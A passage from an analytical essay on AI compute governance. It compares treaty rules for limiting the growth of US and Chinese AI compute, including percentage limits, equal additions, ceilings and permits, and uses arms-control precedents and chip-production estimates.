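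These comparisons use raw FLOP. Nardo suggested measuring an "effective training footprint", which would make the limit even stricter. The footprint includes the compute that went into any earlier model a developer builds on, and it is multiplied by r when a major new method cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r. If methods improve threefold a year and all of that progress counts, a limit that rises only 1.58-fold a year would force the raw FLOP of the largest run to shrink by nearly half every year (1.58 / 3 ≈ 0.53).

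Nardo's target also differs from the rule this comparison began with, which gives each country its own baseline. The target sets one schedule for all of humanity, so it works like an equal but rising ceiling on the size of a training run. The ratio between two countries' largest runs would therefore not stay constant. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been almost exactly at the limit for 2025, while the biggest American models were far above it. The United States would have had to stop while China caught up. Like any cap on single runs, the target also wouldn't restrict a country's total computing capacity.

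One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argued that a limit on training should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. If hardware outgrows the limit, anyone who breaks the rule can easily jump ahead. This objection applies to other growth limits too. Nardo's limit doubles every 18 months, which meets the commenter's condition, but the stock of AI chips has grown much faster than Moore's law. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed could finish the largest training run permitted in 2026 in less than two days.

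Another commenter thought the ceiling should start at the existing level of technology, because otherwise every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some states kept their weapons. The commenter answered that those states could threaten everyone else with embargo or invasion, a power that GPT-4 did not give OpenAI. The strictness of a past baseline therefore depends on its exemptions for what developers have already built, and those exemptions favour the leader.

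### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI proposed similar limits twice in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. In May, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested instead that the world could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to limit how fast "AI capability at the frontier" grows each year. It gave no rate and no way to measure capability growth, and it offered the limit as one option alongside a joint project run by major governments.

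A capability limit would cover improvements in training methods, which a compute limit misses. It would also let a country buy any number of chips to serve customers, as long as its best model didn't improve too quickly.

Capability, unlike compute, has no unit, so nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 50% more capable. A commenter on Nardo's post proposed limiting the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of standard tests, but later noticed that developers could get around the limit by moving into fields the tests didn't cover. OpenAI itself thought that tracking compute and energy use would help an inspectorate, so even a capability limit might depend on counting chips.

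The two kinds of limit can also conflict. Suppose each step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and the agreement permits half a step a year. Effective compute could then grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If better methods alone tripled effective compute each year, compute itself could grow by only about 5%.

### When the limit binds only one side

A percentage limit keeps the ratio of US to Chinese compute constant only if both countries grow at the limit. A limit of 50% a year would constrain the United States, whose stock has been growing by roughly 170% a year. China could still meet MIIT's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, which now requires growth of about 37% a year.

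If the leader in the example grew at 50% and the trailing power at 37%, their stocks after five years would be 759 and 97 units, and the ratio between them would have risen from 5 to 7.9. A limit that restrains only the leader can therefore still leave the trailing power further behind. Beijing would still be better off with the limit, because without it the leader would grow at 170% and, with the trailing power still growing at 37%, the ratio would nearly double in the first year.

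China's plan could satisfy a 50% annual growth limit in 2030 but break it much sooner. Counted from the end of 2025, the limit would have allowed China about 2,390 EFLOPS at the end of 2026 and 12,100 at the end of 2030. The plan's target is comfortably below 12,100, but China passed 2,390 in July 2026. It had about 2,450 EFLOPS by the end of that month, according to the news report *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. Under the limit, it would have had to stop building for the rest of the year, with most of its plan still to come.

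A 50% limit would be hardest on the leading country in the first year. A country that has just tripled its stock to 100 units added about 67 in the past year and could add only 50 in the next, a cut of about a quarter in an industry planning rapid expansion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective annually. After the initial cut, permitted additions would grow by 50% a year, and spending on them could rise by about 15% a year (1.5 / 1.3).

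A percentage limit on national compute could easily take a year or two to slow the developers of the most advanced models, because they could keep growing by outbidding other users for chips, though this might be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two developers start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, so they use about 80% within five years. If a national limit held the total's growth to 50% a year, the same two developers could keep quadrupling for about 1.4 years before they reached 80%.

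### Saving unused growth

A treaty limit of "at most 50% a year" is ambiguous. It could set a schedule in advance, with a cap in year t of S0(1 + g)^t, where S0 is the state's starting compute and g is the permitted growth rate. Or it could set a rolling limit, with each year's cap equal to (1 + g) times the compute the state had at the end of the previous year. A state that grows by less than the limit in one year can make up the difference later under a schedule, but not under a rolling limit.

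Suppose a chip shortage holds the trailing power to 20% growth for two years, so that it has 28.8 units instead of 45. A schedule would still allow it 67.5 units at the end of the third year, which would return the ratio to 5 if it could get the chips. A rolling limit would allow it only 43.2 units, while the leader could have 337.5. The ratio would then be 7.8, and the trailing power could not lower it unless the leader grew more slowly than the limit allows.

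China would therefore have a strong reason to insist on a schedule, especially while American export controls can cause the shortage. The United States would worry about a sudden, legal surge. If the schedule allowed 50% growth a year from China's 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, China would be allowed about 14,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030. If it had only the planned 9,800 by then, it could more than double its stock in 2031. A rolling limit would prevent this, but it would also encourage both countries to buy chips they don't need yet, because a year of slow growth would reduce every later allowance.

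Some flexibility is probably unavoidable, because chips arrive unevenly. China's official stock rose by about 51% in the last quarter of 2025, which would have used up a year's allowance, and by 18% the next quarter. A treaty could let states carry over unused growth for a limited time, say two years, or carry over no more than one year's worth.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a partial precedent. The current text of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, limits developing countries' use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, to zero from 2030. A country may exceed zero in any year to service existing equipment and for a few other purposes, if its ten-year average is no more than 2.5% of its baseline. Averaging lets a country borrow allowance from later years as well as save it from earlier ones. A compute treaty should allow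 only saving, because a country that used three years' growth in one would have the extra chips from then on.

### Different rates for the two countries

If the trailing power may grow faster than the leader, the ratio falls. With rates gL for the leader and gT for the trailing power, the two stocks are equal after

t = ln(R) / ln((1 + gT) / (1 + gL))

If the leader's compute grows at its limit of 30% a year and the trailing power's at its limit of 80%, the leader's fivefold advantage disappears in ln(5) / ln(1.8 / 1.3) ≈ 4.9 years.

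| Year | Leader, 30% | Trailing power, 80% | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 130 | 36 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 2 | 169 | 65 | 2.6 | 104 |
| 3 | 220 | 117 | 1.9 | 103 |
| 4 | 286 | 210 | 1.4 | 76 |
| 5 | 371 | 378 | 1.0 | −7 |

The gap grows for two years before it shrinks, so a government that watched only the gap would at first think the arrangement was failing. After year five, the country that started behind would be ahead, and its lead would keep growing. The treaty would have to set the same growth rate for both countries at parity, or earlier if they had agreed to stop at some other ratio. They would reach a ratio of 2 after only 2.8 years.

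Negotiators can also choose the date of parity first and then calculate the growth limits. To close a fivefold gap in compute in ten years, the trailing power's annual growth factor has to be 5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17 times the leader's, so a 50% limit for the leader would be paired with a limit of about 76% for the trailing power. China would catch up on a schedule that the United States knew ten years ahead, and both could keep adding compute in the meantime. This would not satisfy an American government that is unwilling to lose its lead at all.

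A higher permitted growth rate does little to help a country that can't grow that fast. If the leader's compute grew 30% a year and China's grew at the 37% its target requires, China would take about 31 years to close a fivefold gap.

### The ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol

The original 1987 wording of the Montreal Protocol's *Article 5* (UNEP) let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person delay the treaty's restrictions for ten years to meet its basic domestic needs. Its use could grow during that time, but not above 0.3 kilograms per person.

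A compute treaty would need that ceiling. Suppose the leader immediately accepts a 50% limit on annual growth and the trailing power is exempt for ten years. If the trailing power grows at 92% a year, China's recent pace, it catches up after six and a half years and has 2.4 times as much compute as the leader when the exemption ends. A ceiling at parity would stop it from overtaking the leader. A per-person ceiling like the Protocol's would be much more generous to China, which has about four times as many people as the United States.

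The Protocol also gave developing countries a later baseline. Their cuts would eventually be measured from their average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Nardo chose a past date so that nobody could gain by waiting. A future baseline like the Protocol's gives a country a reason to use more in the baseline years, but the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person restricted how much it could gain.

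For HFCs, a newer group of refrigerants, the current text goes further by adding to the baseline itself. A developing country's baseline is its average use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65% of its baseline for the older HCFCs. A similar addition in a compute treaty would lower the permitted ratio once and then hold it. If the trailing power had 20 units but its growth limit were calculated from a baseline of 40, a common 50% growth schedule would keep the permitted ratio at 2.5, and the trailing power would have to build quickly to use its full allowance.

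The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Protocol was eliminating or sharply reducing chemicals that had substitutes. Using them for ten more years made a country's transition cheaper, whereas ten more years of fast growth in compute could let a country overtake its rival. The Protocol also offered developing countries help. Since 1990 its text has said that their ability to comply will depend on money and technology from richer countries, and a country that doesn't get enough can report this and have non-compliance procedures suspended while the parties consider its case. A faster growth rate for China would need something similar, at least an assurance that it could buy or make the chips, and American export controls currently make both harder.

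## Absolute growth limits

An absolute growth limit would let each state add the same amount of compute, k, every year, however much it already has. A state that starts with S0 units can have, after t years, at most

S(t) = S0 + kt

### The gap stays constant and the ratio falls

If the leader starts with L0 units, the trailing power starts with T0, and both use their full allowance, the absolute gap after t years is

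(L0 + kt) − (T0 + kt) = L0 − T0

The additions cancel, so the gap never changes. This holds even if k varies from year to year, as long as both states add the same amount in each year. The compute ratio is

(L0 + kt) / (T0 + kt) = 1 + (L0 − T0) / (T0 + kt)

The gap in the last fraction is constant and the trailing power's stock below it keeps growing, so the ratio falls towards one but never reaches it. At 40 units a year, the figures are:

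| Year | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio | Gap | Leader's growth | Trailing power's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5.00 | 80 | | |
| 1 | 140 | 60 | 2.33 | 80 | 40% | 200% |
| 2 | 180 | 100 | 1.80 | 80 | 29% | 67% |
| 3 | 220 | 140 | 1.57 | 80 | 22% | 40% |
| 4 | 260 | 180 | 1.44 | 80 | 18% | 29% |
| 5 | 300 | 220 | 1.36 | 80 | 15% | 22% |

In the first year, the same 40 units increase the leader's stock by 40% and the trailing power's by 200%. Both percentages fall as the stocks grow, so most of the catching up happens early. The ratio of the leader's stock to the trailing power's falls to 2 after a year and a half, but takes 19.5 years to reach 1.1.

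The time lag doesn't shrink. The trailing power always needs (L0 − T0)/k years, which is two years here, to reach the leader's current stock. Goldstein and Salib's warning about permanent second place therefore still applies literally, although second place would matter less and less. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader's advantage would shrink over these five years from the equivalent of about 1.5 years of such progress to between three and four months.

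Another way to value the ratio is by how much it would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Larsen works at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. His team's best guess is that a tenth of the compute would make the process about six times slower, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 8 (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*). If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a state with a fifth of the leader's compute would go through it about 3.5 times more slowly, and one behind by a ratio of 1.36 only about 1.3 times more slowly.

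The size of k determines how much growth the leader has to give up. The United States probably added about 7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while China's plan for 2030 requires about 1.6 million a year on average. A k of 1.6 million would let China carry out its plan but cut American additions by almost four-fifths. Over five years, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about 7 to 2. A k of 7 million would not reduce American additions at first, but China might not be able to add as much as the limit allowed.

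Even a generous annual allowance k soon becomes strict if it stays fixed. Worldwide additions of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an allowance equal to this year's additions would cover 40% of what companies would otherwise add next year and 16% of what they would add the year after.

### Retired chips and replacements

Chips fail, and owners discard old ones when newer ones are cheaper to run. A treaty therefore has to specify whether k limits gross additions (everything a country installs in a year) or net additions (what it installs minus what it retires). The gap stays constant only under a net limit.

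Suppose each country retires a fifth of its stock every year. Under a gross limit, the leader loses 20 units in the first year and the trailing power loses 4, while both add 40. The gap then shrinks by a fifth a year:

(0.8L + k) − (0.8T + k) = 0.8(L − T)

After five years the leader has 167 units and the trailing power 141, a ratio of 1.19. Both are approaching 200 units, the level at which a year's retirements equal the whole allowance. A gross limit therefore acts like an equal ceiling, even if the treaty doesn't specify one. If k were 10 units, the implied ceiling would be 50, and the leader's stock would start shrinking in the first year.

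The US government would prefer a net limit. Under a gross limit, it would have a reason to keep old chips running for as long as possible. Retirements would also be less regular than in this example, because countries installed most of their chips recently and many could reach the end of their lives at about the same time.

A net limit that counts chips has the same loophole as a ceiling that counts them, because a country can swap old chips for faster ones. If both states replaced all their chips with ones four times as fast, roughly the step from the H100 to the GB300, the leader would go from 100 units to 400 and the trailing power from 20 to 80 before either used any of its allowance. The ratio would stay at 5, but the gap would quadruple. Uncounted upgrades add the most compute for the country with the most chips, so they turn an absolute limit into something like a percentage limit.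 To prevent this, a treaty could let a country replace the FLOP/s it retires and count any extra against its allowance.

If a limit counts only installed chips, a country could fill warehouses with chips and plug them in when the agreement collapses. Chinese companies have already stockpiled chips in anticipation of export controls, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Counting chips on delivery would close this gap.

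### Counting k in chips or in FLOP/s

Equal numbers of chips provide equal compute only if the chips are equally fast. AI Frontiers describes the American export rules as an effort to keep China's chips a generation behind, and argues that Washington should protect its lead in total compute instead. If the trailing power's new chips were half as fast as the leader's, equal numbers of them would add 40 units of compute a year for the leader and 20 for the trailing power. After five years, their totals would be 300 and 120 units. The gap would have grown from 80 to 180 units, and the ratio would be 2.5.

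The compute ratio moves towards the ratio of the two yearly additions, which is 2 in this case. Negotiators could therefore influence the compute ratio by choosing the allowances. Yearly allowances of 50 units for the leader and 10 for the trailing power would hold it at 5, as a percentage limit does, while equal allowances would move it towards 1.

Counting in FLOP/s avoids the problem of unequal chips, but a fixed k then becomes cheaper to build every year. The price of chips per unit of computing falls by about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that rate, the same allowance would cost about a sixth as much after five years. Meanwhile, developers would want more of the allowance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months. At that pace, a site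 that used an eighth of its country's yearly allowance when the treaty began would need the whole allowance 27 months later.

Governments would therefore come under pressure to raise k. Raising it equally for both countries wouldn't widen the gap. To keep spending on additions level while prices fell by 30% a year, k would have to rise by about 43% a year (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). If k started at 40 units, the leader would have 562 units after five years and the trailing power 482. The gap would still be 80 units, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.17. But total compute would grow exponentially again, which may undermine a treaty meant to slow AI.

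### Permits and Plan A

A government could administer an absolute limit with permits, much as some governments limit emissions. Each year it would auction permits for k units of compute. A company would surrender a permit for every unit it installed and could sell any permits it didn't need. Under a net limit, it would get a permit back for every unit it retired. Officials wouldn't have to decide which companies should get chips, and the auction price would show how much the limit was costing companies.

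The best-developed plan to use compute permits is Plan A, proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Nations would cap growth at one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade" and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors. Buteau, who calls this part of the plan "controlled growth", says the limits would cover new robots as well as new compute.

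Plan A's cap is therefore a percentage limit, even though governments would administer it through permits. The doubling seems to refer to economic growth, controlled through compute permits. Each year, governments would have to convert the permitted percentage into a number of permits, whereas under an absolute limit the treaty would specify the number.

Some of the scenario's limits are global and others would work through national governments. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes worldwide caps on the compute used to run models, which depend on how much privacy users get. The cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, and 100 billion for services with no such protection. The larger cap would allow more than 6,000 times the world's stock at the start of 2026. Rodriguez and Cox explain that there would be no single global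 regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

How the United States and China would divide the permitted growth appears to be a matter for bargaining. The critique objects that Plan A has almost no procedures for governments to settle what each may do with its compute. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided that governments should handle disputes case by case. That may be realistic, but the division could matter more than the total. Suppose the leader and the trailing power together have 120 units, and an agreement lets the total double in a year. There are then 120 permits to divide:

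| Basis of division | Leader's permits | Trailing power's permits | Stocks after a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 100 | 20 | 200 and 40 | 5.00 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 160 and 80 | 2.00 |
| Population, 1 to 4 | 24 | 96 | 124 and 116 | 1.07 |

A single international auction would give more permits to the country whose companies could pay more, probably the leading country. Equal national allowances would also stop being equal if companies could sell permits across the border.

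Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, suggests that an "enforced tie" would appeal to China because it is behind. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate, and would make the resulting systems available to everyone. This could produce a tie between their best models, but not between their stocks of compute. The post raises the concern that, after ten years, an economy growing at 150% a year would be nine times as large as one growing at 100%. That calculation assumes the two start at the same size. If one country started with five times the other's compute and grew at the faster rate, the ratio would reach about 47 over the same period. Equal growth rates would leave it at 5.

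Plan A is therefore a useful model for issuing permits, but not for the equal yearly additions in the 40-unit example. Larsen lists a separate alternative, "GPU Arms Control", under which countries would limit their stock or flow of AI chips. Larsen also says nobody has publicly worked out any of the alternatives in nearly as much depth as Plan A.

### An allowance of zero

If k is zero, neither country may add any compute. Diplomats have argued for decades about a similar rule, a proposed treaty to ban the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons). The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed in 1995 on a mandate to negotiate the treaty. But the Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan blocked the start of talks in January 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks*, 2010).

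Pakistan objects that a ban on production would leave existing stocks unequal. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the Conference in June 2014 that India had accumulated more fissile material, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). He added that the United States and other suppliers had lifted nuclear trade restrictions on India but not on Pakistan. Another Pakistani diplomat argued that the treaty would make a strategic disadvantage permanent, Dawn reported. In a paper for the Conference, Pakistan also questioned the motives of the treaty's supporters, arguing that the keenest already had far more material than they needed and had stopped producing it, so they would lose nothing from a ban. Pakistan still called a production-only treaty a "non-starter" in October 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile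 material ban* (2024).

Those who want to end the production of fissile material first call this "the next logical step". *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from Pakistan's Mission to the UN in Geneva, quotes the phrase and rejects it. Supporters argue that cutting stocks achieves little while states can produce more. Inspectors could also check a production ban at enrichment and reprocessing plants, whereas much of the existing material is in warheads and military stores that governments don't want to open. The 1995 mandate also allows any country to raise the question of existing stocks once negotiations begin.

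These are good reasons to deal with production first, but they don't commit anyone to a second step. Under a production ban, Pakistan would give up its means of catching up with India in exchange for the chance to ask for reductions later. The ban could still help Pakistan if India would otherwise produce faster, because it would stop the gap from growing.

China could make the same objection to a ban on new AI chips, and could also complain about unequal access to supplies, as Pakistan does. But chips don't last as long as fissile material. Plutonium and uranium remain usable for thousands of years, so ending production leaves stocks almost unchanged. If countries retire a fifth of their chips every year and can't replace them, the leader falls from 100 units to 33 in five years and the trailing power from 20 to 7. The gap shrinks from 80 units to 26, but the leader still has five times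 as much compute. A treaty that let countries replace retired chips would be a freeze.

Pakistan's objection is strongest when the allowance, k, is zero and weakens as k rises, because the original stocks become a smaller share of each side's total. At 40 units a year, the leader's first 100 units are a third of its stock after five years. An AI treaty could therefore start with a limit on additions and still reduce the inequality, if the allowance were well above zero and both countries could use it.

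### Yearly additions under a final ceiling

A treaty could also combine the two kinds of rule, letting each state add at most k units a year until it reaches an equal ceiling, C. A state that starts with S0 units and uses its full allowance gets there after

t = (C − S0) / k

If each country adds 40 units a year and the ceiling is 300, the leader reaches it after five years and the trailing power after seven. The gap between them stays at 80 units for the first five years, falls to 40 in the sixth and disappears in the seventh.

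The limit on additions prevents a rush to the ceiling. When both states could double their stocks every year, the gap doubled before it closed. With equal additions, the gap never grows and the trailing state can't expand suddenly. Each government also knows in advance the most its rival can have in any year, which should make planning easier.

The ceiling closes the gap that equal additions would preserve indefinitely. It also keeps a missed year of growth from widening the gap permanently. Suppose a chip shortage stops the trailing power from adding anything for a year, and the treaty doesn't let it carry over its unused allowance. Without a ceiling, the gap would rise to 120 units and stay there, whereas with one the trailing power would still catch up, a year later.

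With k at 20 units a year and C at 300, the United States would reach the ceiling after ten years and then wait four more for China to catch up. Negotiators could postpone parity by raising C, which would leave that wait unchanged, as under a ceiling alone. Lowering k would also postpone parity, but it would lengthen the wait. An American government that could accept eventual parity would therefore prefer a small k, and Beijing a large one.

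Based on the rough figures for the end of 2025, a k of 4 million H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 31 million would stop American growth after five years and let China catch up just over two years later. To catch up by then, China would have to add compute at almost two and a half times the average pace in its plan.

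## Which rule lets the trailing power catch up

Any of these rules can be strict or loose, depending on its numbers. A 50% annual growth limit lets the leader and the trailing power reach a combined 911 units after five years, whereas letting each add 40 units a year brings them to only 520. Comparing the two rules directly would therefore mix up how much compute a rule permits with how it divides that compute, and setting both rules to permit the same total avoids this.

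### The same total under each rule

The two countries start with 120 units. To reach 911 in five years by equal additions, each must add

(911 − 120) / (2 × 5) ≈ 79 units a year

That leaves the leader with 496 units and the trailing power with 416. An equal ceiling of 456 units gives the same total, provided both countries build fast enough to reach it. If each country has its own percentage limit, growth of 44.5% a year for the leader and 69.7% for the trailing power also gives 911 units after five years and brings the two level after ten. A freeze can't reach that total, because it keeps the total at 120.

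| Rule | Year | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio | Gap | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 5 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 | never catches up |
| | 10 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 | never catches up |
| Equal ceiling of 456 | 5 | 456 | 456 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 | 456 | 456 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for both | 5 | 759 | 152 | 5.0 | 607 | 4.0 |
| | 10 | 5,767 | 1,153 | 5.0 | 4,613 | 4.0 |
| 44.5% and 69.7% | 5 | 630 | 282 | 2.2 | 348 | 1.5 |
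| | 10 | 3,965 | 3,965 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 79 units a year each | 5 | 496 | 416 | 1.2 | 80 | 1.0 |
| | 10 | 891 | 811 | 1.1 | 80 | 1.0 |

Replacing equal percentages with equal additions moves 264 of the 911 units from the leader to the trailing power. The world has the same amount of AI compute in year five either way, so a government that only wants to slow AI down has no reason to prefer either rule.

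The totals match only in year five, though. After one year, flat additions allow 278 units and the 50% limit allows 180. By year ten, flat additions allow only 1,702 units, while the 50% limit allows 6,920.

A treaty could avoid both differences by letting the total grow 50% a year and splitting each year's growth equally. Each country could add 30 units in the first year, and that allowance would rise by half every year. The leader would again have 496 units and the trailing power 416 after five years. After ten, they would have 3,500 and 3,420, a ratio of 1.02. Negotiators can therefore settle the pace of growth and its division separately. This version would restrict the leader more at first, because it could add only 30 units in the first year, compared with 50 under the 50% limit and 79 under flat additions.

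### When the trailing power can't use its allowance

All of these figures assume that the trailing power can get as many chips as the rule allows. Suppose instead that it can make only 10 units in the first year and that its production doubles annually, to 20, 40, 80 and 160. Under equal additions of 79 units a year, production holds it back for three years and the allowance for the last two:

20 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 79 + 79 = 248 units

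The trailing power ends with 248 units instead of 416. The leader still has 496, so the ratio is 2.0 and the gap has tripled from 80 to about 247 units. The gap then stays at that level because both countries add 79 units a year from the fourth year on.

The result depends heavily on whether the trailing power can save unused allowances for later.

| Rule | Trailing power's limit, year 5 | What it has | Leader | Ratio |
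|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | 152 | 152 | 759 | 5.0 |
| 44.5% and 69.7%, with saving | 282 | 282 | 630 | 2.2 |
| 79 units each, no saving | 416 | 248 | 496 | 2.0 |
| 79 units each, with saving | 416 | 330 | 496 | 1.5 |
| Equal ceiling of 456 | 456 | 330 | 456 | 1.4 |

Under a 50% limit for both powers, the trailing power's factories can fill its whole allowance, so only the treaty limits its growth. Setting a different percentage for each power suits a country with growing factories fairly well, because the trailing power's allowance rises from 14 units in the first year to 116 in the fifth. Flat additions are most generous in the early years, when the trailing power has the least to install. If it can't save unused allowance for later years, it loses 167 units in the first three.

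A trailing power with slower factories would still gain from equal additions. If its production grew only 30% a year from 10 units, it would have 110 units after five years under either equal additions or the 50% limit. But the leader would have 496 units under equal additions and 759 under the 50% limit, so it would have 4.5 times as many units as the trailing power instead of 6.9 times.

### How many chips China can make

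Two new estimates support the rough 7-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Bernstein, a research firm, puts China's compute in 2025 at 14% of America's, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese news article based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

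New compute is divided even more unequally between the countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, produced about 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship worldwide. Shipment data fit this estimate reasonably well. Huawei delivered 572,000 chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026).

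DIGITIMES (2026) expects all Chinese makers, including Huawei, to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end AI accelerators this year, 136% more than in 2025. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million, which may include foreign chips sold in China. If the average Chinese chip is as fast as Huawei's, DIGITIMES' figure equals about 1.25 million H100s. On a scale where America's 11 million H100-equivalents are 100 units, that is about 11 units, close to the 10 in the example.

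Whether production can keep doubling is much less certain, mainly because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls in December 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use other smuggled HBM. The stockpile will run out this year.

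Even 240,000 may be too many. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Demand is also far ahead of supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

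If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 9 units on the example's scale. Doubling from 10 units would give 40 by then. The estimate is a low case because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 109 to 164 units. The top of that range is about what doubling would give by 2030.

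If both estimates are right, China's production will stay low for several years and then rise steeply. Suppose the trailing power makes 9 units a year for three years, then 35, then 136. Under equal additions without saving, it has about 161 units after five years, only slightly more than the 152 it could have under a 50% limit. But the leader then has 3.1 times as much as the trailing power instead of 5 times, because equal additions also limit the leader's growth.

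Analysts disagree about whether memory is the main constraint. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that the main constraint was the capacity to make advanced processors, where low yields waste much of what Chinese factories produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* argues that it is memory, and estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A breakthrough in HBM could raise output quickly if SemiAnalysis is right, but on Chan's account China would also have to expand advanced processor production, which is difficult too.

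China's chipmakers plan to raise output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that limited production capacity would hold back Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, but that the shortage would probably ease considerably within five years. These are the companies' own hopes, although Liang's timing is similar to Epoch AI's.

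Huawei could also grow quickly and still fall further behind. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) assumed what he considered very aggressive growth in its output, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his projection, Huawei's output still fell as a percentage of Nvidia's, from 5% to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia would be making more and better chips. Epoch AI now thinks his 2025 figure was about right, though it was twice the highest estimate available to him.

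The production-limited case is therefore much more realistic than full use of a large equal allowance, at least until 2028. China's plan to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 supports this, since it would bring China to about 89 units on the example's scale, less than the leader has at the start.

### Imports

China gets chips from smugglers as well as from its own factories. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. An agreement with good monitoring would stop much of this smuggling, and a trailing power that gave up smuggled chips would presumably want legal imports in return.

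Such imports could change the result quickly. Three million H200s, the number McGuire considers, would add about 27 units in a year, more than three times Huawei's output in 2026. He calculates that this would give China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise make until at least 2028 or 2029, and opposes the sales for that reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales could reduce that ratio to about 2.

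Part of the shortage is Beijing's choice. In early November, according to Exame, about 600,000 H200s, equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. China may be protecting its own chip industry, or it may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. If the second reason is right, a guarantee of supply in the treaty would be especially valuable to Beijing.

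### Which measure of being behind matters

After both countries have added their full, equal allowances for five years, the trailing power has 84% of the leader's compute, but the absolute gap is unchanged and the trailing power is still a year behind. Whether it has caught up depends on what the two countries want the compute for.

For the quality of the best model, the ratio matters most. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model performs. In simplified form, quality rises with the logarithm of training compute C:

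quality = a + b × log10(C)

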